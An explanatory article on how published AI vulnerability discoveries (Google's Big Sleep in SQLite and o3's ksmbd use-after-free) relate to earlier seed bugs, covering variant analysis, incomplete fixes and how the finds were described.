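# How published AI vulnerability discoveries described their relation to earlier bugs

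## Seed bugs, variants and the ways two bugs can be related

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its makers did not intend, such as log in with an empty password. Since 2024, AI systems built on large language models have found previously unreported vulnerabilities in widely used software, and companies and independent researchers have published these discoveries partly as evidence of what the systems can do. The new vulnerability was often similar to an earlier bug. In some cases, the researchers had given the system the earlier bug as a starting point. In others, the system came across it in the project's records, or outside reviewers pointed it out after publication. Judging how much a discovery depended on the earlier bug requires some security vocabulary and some history, because people used known bugs to find similar ones long before AI systems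 did.

### Basic terms

Most public vulnerabilities have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2022-22620. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each number refers to a specific vulnerability, so that different parties can be sure they mean the same flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An n-day is one that is already public or has a patch, and it stays dangerous for anyone who has not installed the patch.

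Developers record changes to their code as commits. The diff of a commit lists the lines it removed and added, with a minus or a plus sign in front. A patch is a commit that repairs something, and it can be tiny:

```
-  if (length <= 64) copy(name, length);
+  if (length <= 32) copy(name, length);
```

Suppose the space for the name holds 32 bytes. The old line allowed a buffer overflow, in which a 40-byte name would run past the end and overwrite whatever the program keeps next to it. Another memory error is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using an object after releasing its memory, for instance when a browser deletes an entry from its history list while another function is still reading it. Either error can crash a program and, in bad cases, let an attacker run their own code. Tools called fuzzers find many such errors by running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered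 inputs, such as an image file with a few bytes changed, and recording the ones that crash it.

Security researchers distinguish the sink, where the harmful operation happens, from the root cause, the mistake that makes it possible. In the example, the sink is the copy and the root cause is the wrong limit in the check. In a large program, the two may be many functions apart.

### Variant analysis before language models

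GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* defines variant analysis as using a known vulnerability as a seed to find similar problems. The seed bug is the earlier bug or code change that the search starts from. A variant is a different bug that shares something important with the seed, such as its root cause, a code pattern or the affected object.

Early methods for finding variants included grep, a command that searches text, and painstaking manual audits, according to a talk abstract from the programming conference SPLASH (2020). Later, researchers began to write queries that match code by its structure. Microsoft's *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL, part 1* (2018) describes how this worked for a bug in the Edge browser. A function in Edge fetched a pointer to a block of memory, called into the JavaScript engine, and then used the pointer again. The call could run code from a web page, and that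 code could release the block, which made the last step a use-after-free. Once the analysts understood this root cause, they wrote a query for any function that fetches such a pointer, makes a call that may run JavaScript, and then uses the pointer. It found four more bugs, all of which Microsoft rated critical. Another query, based on a faulty overflow check in Edge's JavaScript engine, found no variants there but several in other Windows components.

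That second result agrees with a rule of thumb in *Variant Analysis*, a set of instructions from the security firm Trail of Bits for AI coding agents. The rule is that one root cause usually appears in several places, and rarely in the module where the first bug was found.

A seed bug can also point to a weak component or a gap in testing. Stone (2022), writing for Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, describes variant analysis as including a closer audit of the component that contained the first bug and changes to the fuzzers that missed it.

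### Why patched bugs have unpatched siblings

When programmers copy code, they also copy its flaws. *A Slicing-Based Approach for Detecting and Patching Vulnerable Code Clones* (2025) cites a privilege-escalation flaw from 2006 in code that 42 systems had reused. Of these systems, 28 were vulnerable, and nobody had previously reported the flaw in 20 of them. Copies also change over time, which makes a shared flaw harder to recognise. Apple and Microsoft each split off their own version of Adobe's font software decades ago. In November 2014 a researcher reported to Microsoft that one font operation did not handle a negative number of arguments. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) recounts that in 2020 attackers exploited the same omission in a different operation of Apple's version.

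Programmers also repeat an assumption without copying code. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) cites a study that applied 135 rules to the Linux kernel and flagged 22,568 suspicious places. Reviewers checked 400 by hand and confirmed 246 as real vulnerabilities.

Two bugs can also be related because the fix for the first was too narrow. Stone calls a patch correct if it prevents all exploitation of the bug, and comprehensive if developers have applied it everywhere it is needed. A patch that is not both is an incomplete fix. FreeType, a font library in the Chrome browser, had one for six years. In 2014 its developers fixed a buffer overflow in the function that reads images embedded in fonts. The fix rejected images that were too large, but it did not check the width and height as stated in the image file. In 2020 attackers exploited a second overflow, which occurred because the program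 cut those numbers from 32 bits to 16 before calculating how much memory to reserve, while a later step used the full values. Stone writes that an earlier check on the original numbers would have prevented both overflows.

Estimates of how often security fixes fall short depend on the counting method. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects and found that 7% did not completely fix the vulnerability. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, started from 25,113 CVE entries with open-source patches. Of these, 1,646 listed more than one patch, and 641 of those, about 2.6% of all the entries, involved an incomplete first fix. In a further 30 or so, the same flaw needed repair at several places in one branch of the code, sometimes because the original report had named only one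 attack path. The true share of incomplete fixes is probably higher than 2.6%, because Qi and colleagues could count a follow-up patch only where the database listed it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, report that links between incomplete fixes and their follow-ups tend to be missing. They had to search 17 databases and bug trackers to collect 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel. Some developers had treated the symptoms of a crash instead of its cause, others had introduced a new error, and others had overlooked similar modules. One patch, for example, repaired several file systems but left out another with the same problem.

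Later code changes can undo even a complete fix. In 2013 developers fixed a use-after-free in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, on every path that led to it. A large code clean-up in December 2016 undid part of the fix. The flaw came back as CVE-2022-22620, which Apple patched in early 2022 after attackers had exploited it. Stone (2022) describes it as the same bug reached by a different path, which is one reason the 2013 test did not expose it.

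### Variants among exploited zero-days

Project Zero kept a list of zero-days that attackers had used against real targets, and its yearly reviews give the best historical figures on variants. In 2020, 6 of 24 such zero-days were closely related to bugs already public. Stone notes that for some of them, changing only a line or two of the earlier exploit was enough to produce a working one. By mid-June 2022, at least 9 of the 18 zero-days listed so far that year were variants. For all of 2022 the count was 17 of 41, according to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), and 8 of those 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

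The only measure for 2021 is looser and does not belong in the same series. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) judged that just two of 58 0-days stood out as novel.

The rise from a quarter to about 40% is not enough to show that patches got worse. Google gives several possible reasons for it, including that defenders had become better at recognising variants, and expects that a combination of them is responsible. The lists also contain only bugs that someone detected and disclosed, so if unfamiliar bugs escape notice more often than familiar ones, the true share of variants is lower.

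These pairings can change. In June 2022, Project Zero matched CVE-2021-39793, an exploited flaw in Google's Pixel phones, with the same bug in a different Linux subsystem. A year later, in its full-year list, Google matched the Pixel flaw with CVE-2021-28664, an earlier exploited flaw.

### Five questions about a pair of bugs

"Variant" covers several relations, and the following questions separate them.

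1. **Who supplied the seed, and did the model see it?** A researcher may put an old patch into the model's instructions, the model may dig it out of the project's history, or a reviewer may name it afterwards. A model may also have read a public patch during training. Qi and colleagues left large language models out of their tests for that reason.
2. **Do the two bugs share code or location?** The two FreeType bugs sit in one function. The Microsoft and Apple font bugs sit in separate products with a common ancestor.
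3. **Do they share a root cause, or only an effect?** Two buffer overflows may have nothing in common except that both overflow a buffer. The answer can depend on the level of description. In FreeType a multiplication went wrong in one case and a shortened number in the other, but behind both lay the failure to check the image's stated size at the start.
4. **Would a full fix of the first have removed the second?** This differs from the test in the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older guide, which asks whether a developer could fix each bug without fixing the other. Two bugs can pass that test and still fall to one thorough patch.
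5. **Is some other known bug closer than the seed?** The most similar bug already public anywhere is the nearest known bug, and the finder may never have heard of it.

Together, the answers give an idea of the distance between a discovered bug and its seed bug. "Distance" is an informal term, and researchers have no agreed unit for it.

### An invented example

Imagine a chat program with a function `copy_name`, which copies a name into a 32-byte buffer and checks nothing. Two other functions call it, and both take the length of the name from an incoming message. Someone reports that a long name in a login message overflows the buffer, and the developers add one line:

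```
read_login(msg):
+   if msg.length > 32: reject
    copy_name(buffer, msg.name, msg.length)

read_invite(msg):
    copy_name(buffer, msg.name, msg.length)
```

An AI system then reports that `read_invite` has no such check.

If a researcher pasted the login patch into the system's instructions, a person supplied the seed and the model saw it. If the system had only the current code, nobody supplied a seed, but the code still contained a hint, because the new check in `read_login` makes it easy to notice that `read_invite` lacks one.

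The two bugs partly match in location. They have the same sink, the copy inside `copy_name`, but the missing lines belong in two different functions.

In both bugs, the root cause is that the program uses a length from an untrusted sender without checking it. If `read_invite` did check the length, but against 64 instead of the correct 32, the same buffer would still overflow, but the root cause would be a wrong limit rather than a missing check.

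The line added to fix the login bug completely closes the reported path but leaves the invitation path open. A single check inside `copy_name` would have closed both. A reviewer who thinks the fix belongs there will call the second bug the result of an incomplete fix. Under the older CVE guide, the two bugs would count as separate vulnerabilities because a developer can fix either caller alone.

Suppose another chat program copied this code years ago, and its developers publicly fixed `read_invite` in 2019. That fix is more closely related to the find than the login patch is, even if neither the researcher nor the system had any information about it. A find can therefore share its seed's root cause and only part of its location, yet be more closely related to a bug in another program.

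### Distance, capability and danger

Glazunov and Brand (2024), in *Project Naptime*, an early Google project on bug-hunting with language models, observe that a large part of security research is finding the right places to look. A close seed narrows that search. Someone who has read the login patch needs only to list the callers of `copy_name` and check the other one, while someone who hasn't must search the whole program without knowing what kind of mistake to expect. Finding the same bug is therefore weaker evidence of unaided discovery when the seed was close. Google Project Zero gave this narrowing of the task as a reason why variant analysis suited the language models of 2024. For comparison, a hand-written query found Microsoft's four critical bugs without a language model.

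Even with a close seed, the task is not trivial, because finding what a patch left unfixed takes more than recognizing similar code. Qi and colleagues tested seven older machine-learning detectors on code from before and after the final patch in a series, where the earlier patch had been incomplete. The detectors had to tell which version was still vulnerable, and their accuracy was between 43% and 49%. They often gave the same label to the original, half-repaired and fully repaired versions of a function.

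How closely a bug resembles an earlier one matters much less to the people who run the software. A close variant can do as much damage as an unfamiliar bug. Attackers also have reason to prefer variants because, as Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, puts it, they take the path of least resistance. Between 2018 and 2020, one group exploited four closely related flaws in Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine, using the same exploitation method each time.

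## Big Sleep and the SQLite stack underflow

Exploited bugs were regularly variants of earlier ones, which was also why Google built Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches source code for vulnerabilities. Google Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind developed it from Project Naptime, and in November 2024 they announced its first discovery in real software. It was a memory error in SQLite, a small open-source database engine that many programs include to store data. The researchers had given the agent a recent change to SQLite's code as a starting point, but the bug was only loosely related to that change.

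### The experiment

Google Project Zero gave two reasons for using language models for variant analysis. First, attackers kept exploiting variants of patched vulnerabilities, so fuzzing was evidently missing them, and searching for them manually was worth the effort for attackers. Second, a fixed vulnerability narrows the model's task by providing a concrete theory that a similar mistake probably remains nearby.

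Until then the team had measured its progress on small programs with known vulnerabilities. It picked SQLite for its first extensive test on real software because of Team Atlanta, a group competing in AIxCC, a contest for automated bug-finding systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Earlier in 2024 Team Atlanta had discovered a less serious bug in SQLite, and Google's researchers wanted to see whether their agent could find a worse one. They proceeded as follows:

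1. They collected a number of recent commits from SQLite's repository.
2. They went through the commits by hand and removed trivial ones and those that changed only documentation.
3. They gave the agent the message and the diff of a commit.
4. They asked it to review the current code for related issues that might still be unfixed.

The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model from early 2024, and had tools for reading the source code and running SQLite in a debugger.

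Step 2 did not restrict the commits to security fixes, so a commit that made queries faster could pass the filter as easily as one that repaired a memory error. The experiment was therefore broader than the argument for it. The team published highlights of one successful run but not the number of commits or failed runs, so nobody outside Google can calculate a success rate.

### A column with the number -1

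SQLite supports virtual tables, which a query can read like ordinary tables although program code produces their contents on demand. The `generate_series` extension, for example, produces a series of numbers, such as 1 to 10 in steps of 1. To plan a query on a virtual table before running it, SQLite passes the query's conditions to a function in the extension. In `generate_series`, that function is `seriesBestIndex`.

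Each condition comes with the number of the column it applies to. SQLite also has an identifier for every row, and a condition on the row identifier has the column number -1. Programmers call a special marker like this a sentinel value. Any function that uses the column number as a position has to treat -1 separately, and `seriesBestIndex` did not. It kept its notes in an array of seven integers, at positions 0 to 6, and for most columns it found the right position by subtracting 1:

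| Condition on | Column number | After subtracting 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | writes to position 0 |
| stop | 2 | 1 | writes to position 1 |
| step | 3 | 2 | writes to position 2 |
| value | 0 | no subtraction | separate code deals with it |
| row identifier | -1 | -2 | writes two places before the array |

An integer here takes up four bytes, so the write landed eight bytes below the start of the array. The crash output in CXSecurity's *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow* (2024), a repost of Project Zero's bug report, confirms this offset. The array was on the stack, where a function keeps its temporary data, so the report calls the error a stack buffer underflow.

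In the release build the team tested, the stray write changed half of the pointer the function used to step through the list of conditions. The program would then follow the damaged pointer in the next iteration of the loop. The team considered this likely to be exploitable, but added that the effect depends on the compiler and its settings.

SQLite's developers had placed an assertion just before the write. An assertion stops the program if a stated assumption is false, and this one required the result of the subtraction to be between 0 and 2. Release builds leave assertions out, but the agent's build included them, so the mistake caused an immediate crash with a line number instead of silent damage.

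### From a vague idea to a crash

The seed in the successful run was commit 1976c3f7, which the team described as fairly large and non-obvious. The agent inferred from the diff that the commit dealt with queries that repeat a condition across branches of an OR, such as "colour is red and size is 1, or colour is red and size is 2". It guessed that the old code had mixed up the numbering of such conditions. It then named two functions in SQLite's query planner, `allocateIndexInfo` and `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`, as the most likely places for a vulnerability.

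After reading the relevant code, the agent modified the test case that came with the commit and ran it. SQLite stopped with an error because the test needed a virtual table for the programming language Tcl, which the team's build lacked. The agent concluded that it needed a different virtual table, searched the source code for built-in ones and chose `generate_series`. It still had not identified a specific bug and was trying to trigger some "incorrect constraint handling" in the planner. Its queries led the planner to call `seriesBestIndex`, which handled a condition incorrectly, though not in the way the agent had guessed.

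The agent's explanation became precise only after the crash. It traced the failed assertion to the column number, noted that row identifiers have the number -1, and wrote a query to produce that case. Its final report correctly gives -2 as the result of the subtraction. The agent mixed up the numbers of the stop and step columns along the way, but this did not affect the outcome.

Google Project Zero compared the run to the work of a human researcher who starts with one idea, thinks of others and ends up reproducing a slightly different bug. Chance played some part, since the missing Tcl module led the agent away from the commit's own test and towards `generate_series`, the table with the flaw. But the model had also learned a good deal about SQLite in training. The team often saw it use `generate_series` straight away when writing test cases, so it might well have reached that table without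 the setback.

### What the seed commit changed

The team wrote that the bug was "only loosely related" to the changes in the seed commit, and SQLite's history supports this. A copy of that history on the hosting site Chisel includes a change from 31 May 2024 intended to "better handle WHERE terms that are common to two or more OR branches" in queries on virtual tables. WHERE terms are a query's conditions, so this description closely matches the agent's summary of the seed commit. The May change has a different identifier, 4edd9b29f5, and belongs to a side branch, so commit 1976c3f7 is probably a later one containing the same work, perhaps the commit that merged it into the main version. This identification is based only on the descriptions.

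If the commit message for the May change is correct, the seed was an ordinary improvement to query planning. The agent assumed that the old code had led to slow query plans or wrong results, and it did not mention memory errors. SQLite's developers also tend to disclose memory errors in their commit messages. Four days before the May change, they described another commit as the fix for "a possible buffer overwrite" in a shell command. It is possible but unlikely that the May change was a security fix and the message left this out.

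The seed and the bug have some things in common. The agent had picked out two functions from the diff, and one of them, `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`, was two calls above `seriesBestIndex` in the call stack when SQLite crashed. The planner passes each condition in a small record that contains the column number and an offset identifying the condition. The seed apparently changed how the planner uses the offset, while the bug came from the column number.

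The seed commit and the bug have different root causes. The commit corrected how the planner tracked conditions, while the bug was a missing special case in an extension. Even a more thorough version of the commit would have left `seriesBestIndex` unchanged. The two share a data structure, but that makes the bug a variant only on a generous reading of the term.

The team did not see the loose relation between the seed commit and the new bug as a problem. It pointed out that in manual variant analysis, understanding one bug in a program often leads a researcher to others. That is a fair description of how people work, but it gives the seed a smaller role than Google's argument for variant analysis did. The commit directed the agent to SQLite's query planning for virtual tables but did not indicate what mistake to look for there. It was still an input to the search, whereas the known bug in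 the later o3 discovery served as a test of the model. The team published no comparison with runs that had no seed or a different one, so it is unclear how much the commit helped.

### Where the faulty code came from

Another change, from August 2024, is much more closely connected to the bug. The code from before that change appears in *series.c* in Debian Linux's package of SQLite 3.46.1. One line there made `seriesBestIndex` skip every condition with a column number below 1, which included the value column (0) and the row identifier (-1).

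SQLite's developers then wanted `generate_series` to make use of conditions on the value column. If a query asks only for values below 100, for example, the extension can stop there instead of producing numbers that SQLite will throw away. The release notes for version 3.47.0 from SQLite (2024) list this enhancement. To make it work, the developers had to stop skipping column 0, and in the updated file from SQLite a test for that one column replaces the old line. In simplified form, the change was:

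```
-  if (column < 1) skip this condition
+  if (column == 0) { note the condition on value; go to the next }
   position = column - 1
```

The old line prevented -1 from reaching the subtraction. The new one excludes only 0, so -1 gets through. The assertion was present in both versions, but it could never fail in the old one. Similarly, a code clean-up in WebKit undid part of a 2013 fix. In SQLite, though, nothing suggests that the removed line had been added to fix a vulnerability.

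Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, dates the enhancement to 22 August 2024 in a forum post (Hipp, 2025). The bug report that CXSecurity reposted gives a 90-day disclosure deadline of 7 January 2025, which puts Google's report at about 9 October, when the bug was about seven weeks old. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the same day they received the report, and released version 3.47.0 without it on 21 October. A later copy of Debian's *series.c* again tests for all column numbers below 1, and now treats a condition on the row identifier like a condition on the value.

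The August change introduced the bug, but it was not itself an earlier bug, so the find does not count as a variant of it. The change still matters for judging how hard the bug was to find, because the August diff shows the old line next to its narrower replacement, where a careful reviewer could spot the mistake. The change was recent enough to be in the team's collection of commits, but Google has not said whether it was included or what the agent did with it.

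In the published run, the agent had the May work and the current code, and it had to find `seriesBestIndex` another way. The weak link to the seed therefore makes the find better evidence of independent discovery than a close variant would be. However, the agent found the bug by running queries on a build with assertions enabled, not by reasoning from the code, and it understood the mistake only after a query crashed.

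Hipp brought up the August change because of a different fault. When a query asked for values below 5.5, the new code rounded the limit down to 5 and so left out 5 itself. Hipp said he had not considered that the limit might not be a whole number. The query returned a wrong answer but caused no memory error. This fault is closer in origin to Big Sleep's bug than anything in the seed commit is, but the discussion took place in March 2025, too late to have helped the agent.

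### Whether fuzzing would have found it

A single short query triggers the crash, yet fuzzers had not found the bug first. Google Project Zero attributed this mainly to how people had set up the fuzzers. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, tested SQLite without the `generate_series` extension. Another test program for fuzzers included an older version of the extension that did not have the bug. A code review at Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, helps explain why that version was outdated. According to a comment in the reviewed code, a programmer had copied `generate_series` from SQLite's source. Such a copy does not automatically receive later changes to the original.

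A third setup would have tested the same command-line program that the agent used, but few people seem to have run that setup. The team tried this target with AFL, a widely used fuzzer. They checked that the example inputs contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`, then ran AFL for 150 CPU-hours without finding the bug. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary of SQL terms did not reveal it either. The team concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if one of the examples was already very close to the crashing query.

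AFL favours inputs that reach code no earlier input has reached, and the team noted that this is a poor guide to this bug. A query with a harmless condition on the start column already executes the faulty lines, so AFL doesn't favour a query that comes closer to putting a condition on the row identifier.

The test was modest, since 150 CPU-hours take less than ten hours on a 16-core machine. The team also conceded that AFL is not the best tool for SQL, because most of the inputs it produces are invalid and SQLite rejects them at once. It thought a fuzzer written for the target would probably be at least as effective as the agent. The bug was therefore hard for one general-purpose fuzzer to find. The long history of fuzzing SQLite adds little evidence of difficulty, because the faulty lines had existed for only seven weeks and neither of the two main fuzzing setups had contained them.

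### The claim to be first

The team wrote that it believed its discovery was the "first public example" of an AI agent finding a previously unreported, exploitable memory error in "widely used" software. "Public" allows for earlier finds that nobody announced, and "exploitable" distinguishes the bug from the one Team Atlanta had found in the same program. Team Atlanta's bug was a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use an address that points to nothing. An attacker can usually do little with such an error except crash the program.

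Two of the qualifications are open to question. The team judged the bug exploitable from its analysis of the memory layout but did not publish a working exploit. "Widely used" fits SQLite as a whole better than the affected part. According to the bug report on CXSecurity, `generate_series` is on by default only in SQLite's command-line shell and not in the library that other programs include, which limits the impact. That report names Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero as the finder and does not mention Big Sleep or any AI involvement.

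### How others retold the discovery

Outside accounts made the link to an earlier bug sound closer than it was. The security news site SC Media reported that the researchers had given the agent a previous SQLite vulnerability as its starting point, although the seed of the successful run was probably not a security fix. A summary in Slashdot's *Google's Big Sleep LLM Agent Discovers Exploitable Bug In SQLite* stated that the bug "was found through variant analysis". That names the method accurately, but a reader who knows the usual meaning of the term will assume that the new bug resembled an old one.

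The software developer Willison (2024), in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quoted Google's reasons for choosing variant analysis and drew the general lesson that language models are great at matching patterns, so giving them the pattern of an earlier vulnerability is a great way to find new ones. He did not mention that the SQLite bug was only loosely related to the seed. His lesson may hold in other cases, but this bug is weak evidence for it because the seed did not contain the bug's pattern.

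Google's presentation invited this reading. Near the start of its post, the team used a previously fixed vulnerability as an example to explain its method. It mentioned how loosely the bug was related to the seed only later, in the walk-through of the run.

### A second SQLite bug, found from traces of an attack

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another vulnerability in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965. Writing for Google in *A summer of security*, Walker (2025) said the agent discovered the flaw "based on intel from Google Threat Intelligence", the company's group that tracks attackers. This time the agent had not started from a known bug or a commit. Walker described the flaw as "known only to threat actors" and at risk of exploitation. He wrote that Google had predicted its imminent use and believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit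 a vulnerability in the wild.

In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not immediately tell which vulnerability they meant to use. The group passed its limited indicators to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google would not say who the attackers were or what the indicators were. On this account, "predict" is a strong word, since the attackers already had the vulnerability and Google was trying to identify it.

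MITRE's official entry, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Walker's statement instead credits the agent with the discovery and mentions no individual researcher. Google has not published a record of the agent's steps like the one from 2024, so it is unknown how Stolyarov and the agent divided the work.

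The bug involved aggregate terms, the parts of a query that compute something over many rows, such as a sum or a count. A query could contain more of them than SQLite had columns available. MITRE classifies the root cause as a numeric truncation error, in which a program cuts a number short to fit a smaller space. The second FreeType overflow came from the same kind of mistake. The Hacker News (2025) quotes SQLite's maintainers, who warned that an attacker able to insert SQL statements into an application might cause a read past the end of an array. The history in SQLite's *Check-in 6e1f97d99b* (2025) dates the fix to 27 June 2025. Since then, SQLite has immediately rejected queries with too many aggregate terms.

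This bug and the one from 2024 were both in SQLite but otherwise have little in common. The 2024 bug was in an extension and came from an overlooked sentinel value. It is hard to judge how similar the new bug is to other known bugs, because Google named no earlier bug for comparison. The agent's users had the advantage of knowing that a working vulnerability existed, while a researcher starting from an old patch can only hope that one does. If the indicators also pointed to SQLite, or to a certain type of query, they may have narrowed the search more than commit 1976c3f7 did.

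Some press coverage again went further than Google. Android Central's *Google is doubling down on cybersecurity using AI* said hackers "were already exploiting" the flaw, whereas Walker had written only of a risk. The CVE entry includes an April 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which rated the state of exploitation as proof of concept, the level below active exploitation.

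## o3 and the ksmbd use-after-free

Google's researchers gave Big Sleep a commit to start from. In spring 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan instead used an earlier bug to test o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. He gave it code containing a vulnerability he had already found, without mentioning the vulnerability, and counted how many of its answers described it. One answer described a different vulnerability that he had not known about, in the same file and involving the same object in memory.

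### The benchmark bug

ksmbd is a file server that runs inside the Linux kernel. It uses SMB (Server Message Block), the protocol behind shared folders in Windows. The older Linux server for this protocol, Samba, runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. ksmbd's developers wanted something lighter and faster, but a memory error in ksmbd damages the kernel itself, and the messages that trigger it can come from another computer.

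When a client logs in, ksmbd creates a session, a record that the client's later requests refer to. The session contains a pointer, `sess->user`, to a separate object describing the user. In both bugs, ksmbd frees this user object while other code can still use it.

Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, explains that he found the first one, CVE-2025-37778, by hand. It is in the code for Kerberos, a login system in which a trusted server issues tickets that other servers accept. If a client logs in again on a session that is already valid, one function frees the old user object and calls a second function to put a new one in its place. The second function can return without doing so. The session then points to memory that the kernel may have given to something else. In simplified form:

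```
krb5_authenticate(session):
    if session is valid: free(session.user)
    ksmbd_krb5_authenticate(session)   // may not set a new user

smb2_sess_setup(session):
    krb5_authenticate(session)
    read session.user.flags            // the object may be gone
```

Heelan thought the bug made a good benchmark because it is neither trivial nor very complicated. To find it, a reader has to work out how the session becomes valid, notice that the second function does not always replace the user, and realise that other code uses the pointer afterwards. But he could explain the whole path to a colleague in ten minutes, and following it takes little knowledge of the rest of the kernel.

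### Two experiments of 100 runs

Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automatic bug-finding system, so he selected the code by a rule that a program could follow. He included the function that handles session setup requests and every function reached from it within three levels of calls. He also included the code that receives requests, chooses a handler for them and closes connections, for a total of about 3,300 lines. However, he used his knowledge of the Kerberos bug to set the rule, choosing three levels because the bug required it.

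The model had no tools and could not run anything. In the system prompt, Heelan described ksmbd and the attackers it might face, asked for use-after-free bugs, and urged the model to report nothing rather than something false. He had not tested whether the wording helped, and compared the prompt to "saying a prayer". He sent the same request 100 times. For the second experiment, he included the handlers for all SMB commands, about 12,000 lines in total, and again sent the request 100 times.

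| Code in the prompt | Model | Runs that found the Kerberos bug |
|---|---|---|
| about 3,300 lines | o3 | 8 of 100 |
| about 3,300 lines | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 of 100 |
| about 3,300 lines | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 100 |
| about 12,000 lines | o3 | 1 of 100 |

In the first experiment, o3 also concluded in 66 runs that the code contained no bug, and it produced 28 false positives. With the 8 successes, these figures add up to 102, although there were only 100 runs. Heelan does not comment on the discrepancy. He counts successes and no-bug conclusions by run but false positives by report, so one or two runs may have produced more than one report, or one of the figures may be wrong.

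Heelan reads the results as a two- to threefold improvement of o3 over Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The counts are small, however, and if both models had the same true success rate, a gap at least as wide as 8 against 3 would still appear in about one of every five such experiments. The comparison may also have been uneven, because a commenter in the Hacker News thread *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB* suspected that Heelan had given Sonnet no room to think before answering. Chance is a less likely explanation for o3's drop from 8 to 1 when it had more code to read, since the same calculation gives about one in 30.

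Among the other runs of the second experiment, Heelan found a report of a use-after-free in a different handler. He confirmed that the bug was real, and it is now CVE-2025-37899.

Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50 "in this case", but did not show how he calculated it. He may have meant the second experiment's two correct reports in 100 runs, but he did not publish its number of false positives. The first experiment had a much better ratio, with 8 correct reports to 28 false ones. Willison (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, wrote that o3 found the new bug in 1 of 100 runs, which fits Heelan's account of a single report. A Telegram post in the database of CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives about 1 of 50 runs instead. This figure seems to be Heelan's signal-to-noise ratio, mistaken for the share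 of runs that found this bug.

### The logoff bug

SMB version 3 allows a client to open a second connection and bind it to a session that already exists. ksmbd may then be working on two requests for the same session at once, each in its own thread. When one of them is a logoff, the handler waits for other requests to finish, marks the session as expired, frees the user object and sets the pointer to null, the value for "points to nothing". The mistake is in the waiting, which covers only requests on the handler's own connection. The following order of events is therefore possible:

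| Connection A | Connection B |
|---|---|
| | starts a request that needs the user object |
| receives a logoff and waits for A's other requests | still working |
| frees the user object | |
| | reads the user object, which no longer exists |
| sets the pointer to null | |

If B reads the pointer after A has set it to null, the result is a less serious null-pointer dereference. o3's report distinguished the two outcomes and explained why nothing prevents them. ksmbd keeps a reference count of the threads using each session and frees the session only when the count reaches zero, but it keeps no such count for the user object.

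Heelan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly discussed a language model finding a vulnerability "of that nature", meaning one that depends on how simultaneous connections share an object. Like Google's claim about SQLite, his claim to a first is carefully limited.

### A seed for the experimenter, not for the model

The Kerberos bug counts as a seed bug for Heelan, because he compared the new bug with it, but not for o3. Unlike Big Sleep, o3 received no commit to start from, and no advisory or hint that the code contained a known bug.

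o3 still had some help, because it was asked to look for use-after-free bugs, and both the benchmark bug and the new one were of that type. In a later experiment in *slice*, the developer noperator ran a deliberately permissive query for use-after-free patterns over all of ksmbd, about 26,400 lines, and got 1,722 candidates. Knowing the type of bug therefore rules out a lot of code but still leaves many places to check.

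The code in the prompt also still contained the Kerberos bug. Both handlers call the same function to free `sess->user`, so finding one call might have led the model to examine the other more closely. The published report contains no evidence of this. It does not mention Kerberos, and it came from a different run than the one that found the Kerberos bug. But a final report does not fully record how a model reached its conclusion. Repeating the experiment with the Kerberos bug fixed would show whether its presence mattered, but Heelan published no such run.

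Heelan's knowledge of ksmbd, which he had been auditing for some time, probably mattered more after the runs than before them, because someone had to pick the one true report out of dozens of false ones. A commenter on Hacker News made this point and added that the real gains would come from automating the checks. Another suggested letting the model send its own inputs to an unmodified copy of ksmbd and having KASAN, a tool that detects memory errors in the kernel, confirm any hit. Heelan's setup had no such check. The new bug turned up while Heelan was testing o3 on a known one, and the same thing later happened on a larger scale with the benchmark CyberGym.

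### The new bug exposes a bad fix

Heelan had already written a patch for the Kerberos bug. It set the pointer to null right after freeing the object, so that later code would see that the user was gone:

```
-  if session is valid: free(session.user)
+  if session is valid: free(session.user); session.user = null
```

When Heelan read o3's report, he realised that setting the pointer to null was not enough. The logoff handler already did this and was still vulnerable, because another thread could use the object in the short time between freeing it and clearing the pointer. The same was true of the Kerberos code. Heelan had used session binding to reach an earlier ksmbd bug, but had not thought of it here.

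Heelan's post calls his patch, *ksmbd: Fix dangling pointer in krb_authenticate*, the fix he "proposed", but the kernel's developers had accepted it. A copy on the mailing list of openEuler, a Linux distribution, shows that it went into the stable kernel 6.6.88. The incomplete fix therefore reached users, and the remaining flaw received its own number, CVE-2025-37924.

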